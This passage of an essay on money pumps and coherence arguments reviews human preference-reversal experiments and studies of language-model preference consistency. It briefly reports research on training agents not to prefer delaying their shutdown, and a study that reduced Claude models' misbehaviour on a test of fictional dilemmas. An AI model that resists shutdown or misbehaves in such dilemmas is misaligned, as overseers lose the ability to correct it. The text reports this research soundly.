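| Unpatched agent in the £3 pump | Yes | Yes, but cyclic | No |
| The same agent after reversing one preference | Yes | Over the three goods, but not over gambles | No |
| Agent with gaps that follows DSM | Yes | Not in general | No |
| Fully converted agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

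Complete preferences may be more stable than incomplete ones even if a DSM agent has no reason to fill its gaps. Thornley concedes that such an agent may be indifferent to filling them, because doing so would never make it act against its current preferences. But once it prefers B to A, it has a reason not to reopen the gap, since it might then choose A. Gaps that closed by accident would therefore tend to stay closed, making the agent's preferences more complete over time. If an agent had 100 gaps, and each had a 1% chance a year of closing by accident, about 40 would have closed after 50 years. A designer who wanted the gaps to last would have to give the agent a reason to protect them.

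Omohundro's prediction requires the utility function to be explicit, because he expects systems to write their goals down and protect them. Shah thinks an agent with such a function would usually pursue goals in the ordinary sense. An agent can store an explicit function only if the function is fairly simple, which excludes the enormous functions that describe twitching. Neither Wentworth and Lorell's contracts nor Grace's pressure shows that an agent would write down a utility function, since an agent can follow a complete ranking, or a fixed set of trade-offs, without assigning a number to anything.

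Patches could still make that last step much easier. If an agent's patches made it satisfy all four axioms, it could find its utilities by the method used for the traveller's three cities. For 1,000 options, this would take 998 questions, one for each option between the best and the worst. However, many patches that protect an agent from exploitation don't bring it closer to the axioms. DSM leaves gaps in the agent's preferences, Machina's agent still violates independence, and rounding off small risks creates new violations of independence. An agent that relied on these patches could keep adding them indefinitely and never have consistent answers to the 998 questions.

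## What experiments show about repaired agents

Experimenters have run money pumps on people and recorded how those people responded. Most of these experiments use a pattern called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They asked people to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, then to put a price on each. The safe bet might be a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, and the long shot an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. These bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85, but many people choose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports that 32.1% of responses followed this pattern when subjects played for real payoffs, and 4.8% followed the opposite one.

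A trader can exploit someone who chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at, say, $3 and the long shot at $5. The trader sells them the long shot for $5, lets them swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer and without a bet.

Having money at stake does not make people consistent. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. They paid one group according to its answers and another a flat $7. In the group with money at stake, 70% of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices people gave, compared with 56% in the flat-fee group.

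### Seeing the pump and changing nothing

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records a college student's response to a money pump. His long shot offered an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. His safe bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. He chose the safe bet all three times and always priced it at 400, but he priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and then 550.

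When Lichtenstein pointed out to a subject that he was choosing the safe bet but bidding more for the long shot, he said he had no qualms about it. She called the pattern irrational, and he replied that maybe he just liked to go with the sure thing. She then talked him through a money pump, in which he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 401, a loss of 149. Before the round was over, he noticed that he was losing money, and he agreed that his answers were inconsistent.

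He could have repaired the inconsistency by pricing the long shot below 400 or by choosing it over the safe bet. He rejected the first because he would not have sold the long shot for 399, and the second because he still preferred to play the safe bet. He said he might change something if he had longer to think, but the interview ended with his answers unchanged.

The student probably made his mistake in pricing the long shot. He defended the price of 550 as roughly a third of 1,600, which leaves out the two-in-three chance of losing 150 points. With the losses included, the long shot is worth 385 points on average. At that price, the pump would have stopped working, and he could have gone on choosing the safe bet. A money pump shows an agent that some of its answers conflict, but the agent has to work out which one is mistaken.

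This is one interview about imaginary losses, so it is weak evidence of how often people refuse to repair themselves. But it shows that someone can understand an exploit, accept that it could go on indefinitely, and still find every available repair worse than the inconsistency. Omohundro's argument, by contrast, assumes that a system that notices a fault will want to remove it.

### Faulty prices and real cycles

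Most preference reversals seem to have a cause other than cyclic preferences, even though they look like cycles. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 with people who had priced a safe bet and a long shot, by asking them to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Braga reports the results for 620 reversals in which the sum lay between the person's prices for the two bets. Someone with cyclic preferences would choose the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the money, and the money over the safe bet, but this happened in only 10% of cases. In 65.5% of cases, the person chose the money over either bet, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum.

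Most of these people had therefore set a price for the long shot that conflicted with their own choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people starting from the prize when they name a price and not adjusting enough for the chance of losing. An agent with this fault can repair it by changing how it sets prices. It can keep all its strict preferences between the options, so it gives up less than it would by breaking a cycle.

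People sometimes have cyclic preferences. In experiments that the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1989 and 1991, 576 people made choices but never set prices. Each set of three choices compared a safe bet, a long shot and a sum of money. Of 1,856 sets, 13.9% formed a cycle in the direction predicted by regret theory, and 2.9% formed one in the other direction. In regret theory, people compare what they won with what the other option would have paid. Someone with such preferences may be harder to correct than someone who has misjudged a price, so money pumps may not work on these cycles as they did on preference reversals.

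### What people do after losing money

In 1985, Joyce Berg and two colleagues ran one of the first experiments to take real money from people who showed preference reversals. Subjects chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and then repeated both tasks. After the first run, the experimenters put one group through a round of the money pump for every pair on which they had reversed. They had told this group that they might have to make any trade that fitted their answers, but had not mentioned the pump.

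| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals fell by a third in the pumped group and by a ninth in the other. But the pumped group started with more of them, and the two groups ended up almost level, so chance could explain part of the difference. There was also little sign of repair in advance in the first run. People who knew they might have to trade on their answers reversed more often than people who didn't. Their price gaps (the difference between the two prices in a reversal) were smaller, though, so a trader would gain less from each round.

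In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu gave 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. Anyone whose prices contradicted their choice lost money to a money pump and had to answer again for the same pair until the two agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed their preference in this way, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Sixteen people reversed on the second pair and seven on the third.

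| When the person first reversed | People | Reversed on the third pair |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 29 | 0 |
| Second pair | 11 | 1 |
| Not on either | 43 | 6 |

Of the 40 people who had already lost money to the pump, one reversed on the third pair, compared with six of the 43 who had not. The first group reversed less often even though only they had earlier shown that they were prone to reversals. The correction was also fairly general, because each new pair had different prizes and odds. In the earlier model's terms, one patch closed several exploits, although all of them used the same trick.

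These people repaired themselves in that each decided which answer to change, but the experimenters supplied the losses and wouldn't let anyone move on without a repair. Braga adds that the subjects had no chance of playing the bets, so the bets' worth didn't matter to them. Someone could pass the test by always putting the higher price on whichever bet they had chosen. That rule is a local patch that takes very little effort, and it is enough for an agent that only wants to avoid this pump. It wouldn't help the agent decide whether $3 or $5 was a sensible price.

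An experiment by the economist Peter Bohm, published in 1994, may show people correcting themselves before anyone exploits them. Bohm gave 26 Swedish students who wanted to buy a used car five days to choose between a Volvo and an Opel and to bid for both. Twenty-two bid more for the car they had chosen, and the other four bid the same for each. Braga suggests that with so much time and only one pair to consider, the students may have noticed that their bids should agree with their choice. But he doubts that a reliable Volvo and a livelier Opel resemble a safe bet and a long shot, so the students may have had no inconsistency to repair.

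### Whether the correction spreads

A repair that works only where the loss occurred leaves an agent open to the same exploit elsewhere. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) reports that people whom a market-like setting had made consistent remained consistent outside it, even when the choices were hypothetical and the lotteries had environmental prizes. One prize was seeing a grizzly bear (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*). The subjects stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot and seldom by changing which bet they chose.

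People may not need to lose anything to learn this. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren taught subjects about money pumps with hypothetical examples and, as Loomes and colleagues report, found the same effects as with real losses. The subjects changed their own answers, but a teacher had found the exploit for them. This gives some support to Omohundro's view that an agent can remove a fault before anyone exploits it, provided somebody has recognized it.

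The correction also spread to bets that had nothing to do with reversals. After a real or hypothetical pump, people tended to put lower values on other low-probability lotteries, including ones they were not comparing with anything. If people generally overprice long shots, as Tversky and his colleagues' results suggest, this is a good general repair, because it can close more exploits than the one that prompted it. But an agent that had priced some of those lotteries correctly would now turn down bets it had reason to accept.

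### Markets without a money pump

Loomes and colleagues point out that most people rarely meet a transparent money pump outside a confidence trick, so they tested whether ordinary trading would have the same effect as one. They divided 175 students into 33 groups, which repeatedly bought and sold a safe bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18). Each auction had six rounds, and after every round the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

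| Prices used | Usual reversals, round 1 | Usual reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 for selling prices and from 49 to 53 for buying prices. The students had several chances to correct themselves, but nothing in the auctions penalized a reversal. A person who asks too much for the long shot may fail to sell it and learn nothing about how that price conflicts with a later choice. The auctions did reduce another inconsistency in the same students, the tendency to demand more for a bet than they would pay for it.

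An experiment that James Cox and David Grether published in 1996 had seemed more encouraging. People in groups of five competed to sell a bet, and the person with the lowest asking price sold at the second-lowest. Each auction took place five times. Among people who chose the safe bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75.0% to 27.8%. But among people who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safe bet higher rose from 8.3% to 33.3%.

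Loomes and colleagues suspect that people in such auctions move their prices towards the last market price, even though it has no bearing on what a bet is worth to them. The market price is the second-lowest asking price, which is below what most sellers asked, so this lowers prices. It affects the long shot more, because people disagree more about its value. The result can look like a repair although nobody has compared their prices with their preferences.

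Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, ran two experiments on what moves the prices. They found strong support for the idea that people lower their bids after a bad outcome, and little support for the idea that they follow the market price. Limited trading removed the usual reversal, but further trading produced the opposite one, in which people chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet.

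A trader can exploit the new prices by running the pump in reverse. If someone chooses the long shot but prices it at $2 and the safe bet at $3, the trader sells them the safe bet for $3, swaps it for the long shot, and buys that back for $2. These people had repaired themselves without instruction, but their rule was to lower a price after a loss, even if their prices and choices already agreed. The experiment is a human example of a patch that closes one exploit and opens another. It also supports one use for an explicit utility function, since an agent with one could check each new price against it.

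### Consistency in language models

Most experiments on AI systems compare how consistent different models are, and few test one system before and after a repair. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose the outcome they preferred from each of many pairs, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of trios of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

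The larger models, trained on more data, were more consistent, but nobody had money-pumped them and they hadn't inspected their own preferences. So this evidence supports Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will look more like expected utility maximizers, but not his explanation that they will change themselves to become so. Even a low rate of cycles leaves an agent exploitable, because a trader needs only one. At a 1% rate, an agent with 1,000 options would still have more than 1.6 million cycles.

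*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the idea that a language model's answers come from one utility function. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some apparent cycles could be noise around a consistent ranking. The paper tests for this using strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every model violated this condition on every dataset, and the violations exceeded what the same kind of noise on every option could explain (p < 0.01).

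The two findings are compatible, because a model can violate the condition without having a cycle. For example, it might pick A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Its majority choice in each pair still ranks A first, B second and C third.

A single ranking can also produce violations if the model's values vary more for some options than for others. Suppose it always values A at 2 and B at 1, but its value for C varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. It will pick A over B every time, B over C 69% of the time, and A over C 84% of the time, but the condition requires it to pick A over C every time. The method in *Utility Engineering* allows for this by letting the amount of noise differ between outcomes. The violations are therefore strong evidence against the simplest form of noisy utility, in which noise affects every option equally,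 but weaker evidence that the model has no utility function at all.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes instead that a model's answers draw on several rankings. Such a model would resemble the board of Alice, Bob and Carol. If it used each director's ranking a third of the time, it would pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two times in three. If it would also pay £1 for each swap that the ranking in use favoured, a trader could lead it round the £3 pump by repeating any offer it refused. Its developers couldn't remove the cycle by correcting any one ranking, because all three are already consistent, so they would have to choose one or combine them.

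*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) looks at single choices more closely. A language model gives each possible next word or symbol a score, and picks one with a probability that grows with its score. When the model has to answer with a single symbol, this procedure is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of choice, in which the probability of picking option i is

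P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)),

where uᵢ is the score of option i. The scores can therefore serve as utilities. With scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first option 73% of the time.

An agent that chooses in this way can lose money even if its scores are consistent. Suppose a trader asks it to pay £1 for nothing, and paying scores 1 less than refusing. The agent will pay 27% of the time, losing about £27 over 100 offers. Its developers could stop this without changing its utilities by applying a local patch to its choice rule, so that it always picks the option with the higher score.

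The paper found that models were coherent about the economic content of their options, but their choices also varied with features that should make no economic difference. A trader might be able to exploit this. Suppose a model will pay 50p to swap one good for a similar one whenever the trader lists the new one first. The trader lists Y first when the model holds X, then X first when it holds Y. After both swaps, the model has its original good back and has paid the trader £1. A utility function defined only over the goods would rule this out, because the order of the list would no longer affect the model's choices.

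Attitudes to risk also varied nearly fourfold between model families, enough to change which investments the models ranked highest. These estimates describe a model's preferences before it reasons about a question, so it might choose differently after reasoning at length. But the variation suggests that even if training makes models more consistent, it does not lead them all to the same utility function.

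### Repairs that developers make

Developers sometimes leave a language model's cyclic preferences in place and change how they use them. They often train one model by having another judge and rank its answers, and *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that these rankings are often cyclic. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no answer beats both of the others. Some training methods therefore look for the mix of answers that does best against its strongest rival. In this example, that mix gives each answer a third of the time and wins half of all comparisons against any rival. *Back to Blackwell* extends the approach to judges that score answers on several criteria, each of which may have cycles.

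Training can also give an agent preferential gaps on purpose. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and four co-authors trained simple agents that moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward depended on how many coins an agent collected compared with the most it could have collected by that shutdown time. If 3 coins were available before an early shutdown and 4 before a late one, collecting all 3 or all 4 earned the same reward. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same shutdown time, and the agents could not remember their earlier attempts, so they did best by choosing the time at random.

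The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose between shutdown times at random. Random choice could indicate either a gap in their preferences or indifference, but the researchers designed the scoring to prevent indifference. An indifferent agent would start to prefer the late shutdown if a fifth coin were added before it. These agents would have no reason to, because the extra coin would not raise the best score for shutting down late. The experiment is some evidence that an agent can become good at a task without acquiring complete preferences, though programs this simple are weak evidence about more capable agents. The researchers also imposed the gaps from outside, and the agents had no opportunity to fill them.

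*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) tested how far the effects of developers' training carry over to new situations, though it studied AI models' conduct rather than money pumps. Older Claude models trained directly on cases like those in a behaviour test did better on that test but not on separate audits. KataGo similarly learned to stop one version of the ring attack but still lost to others. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over more widely, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. If preferences respond to training as conduct does, training a model on examples of one money pump may teach it to recognize those examples without repairing the preferences behind them.

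No published experiment seems to have let an AI system choose how to repair its own preferences. In all the work on AI described here, either developers made the changes or consistency was a by-product of training. Omohundro predicted what a system would choose for itself, so these results do not test his prediction directly.

Researchers could adapt Lichtenstein's interview to test how a model repairs its preferences. They could find a cycle in the model's choices, run a money pump on it with a budget it had reason to conserve, and then offer it several repairs. The model might reverse one preference, adopt a rule such as DSM for any gaps in its preferences, or write out a utility function to govern its later choices. The researchers would have to implement the chosen repair and test the model again on new goods, because a model might recommend a utility function in conversation but keep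 choosing as before.
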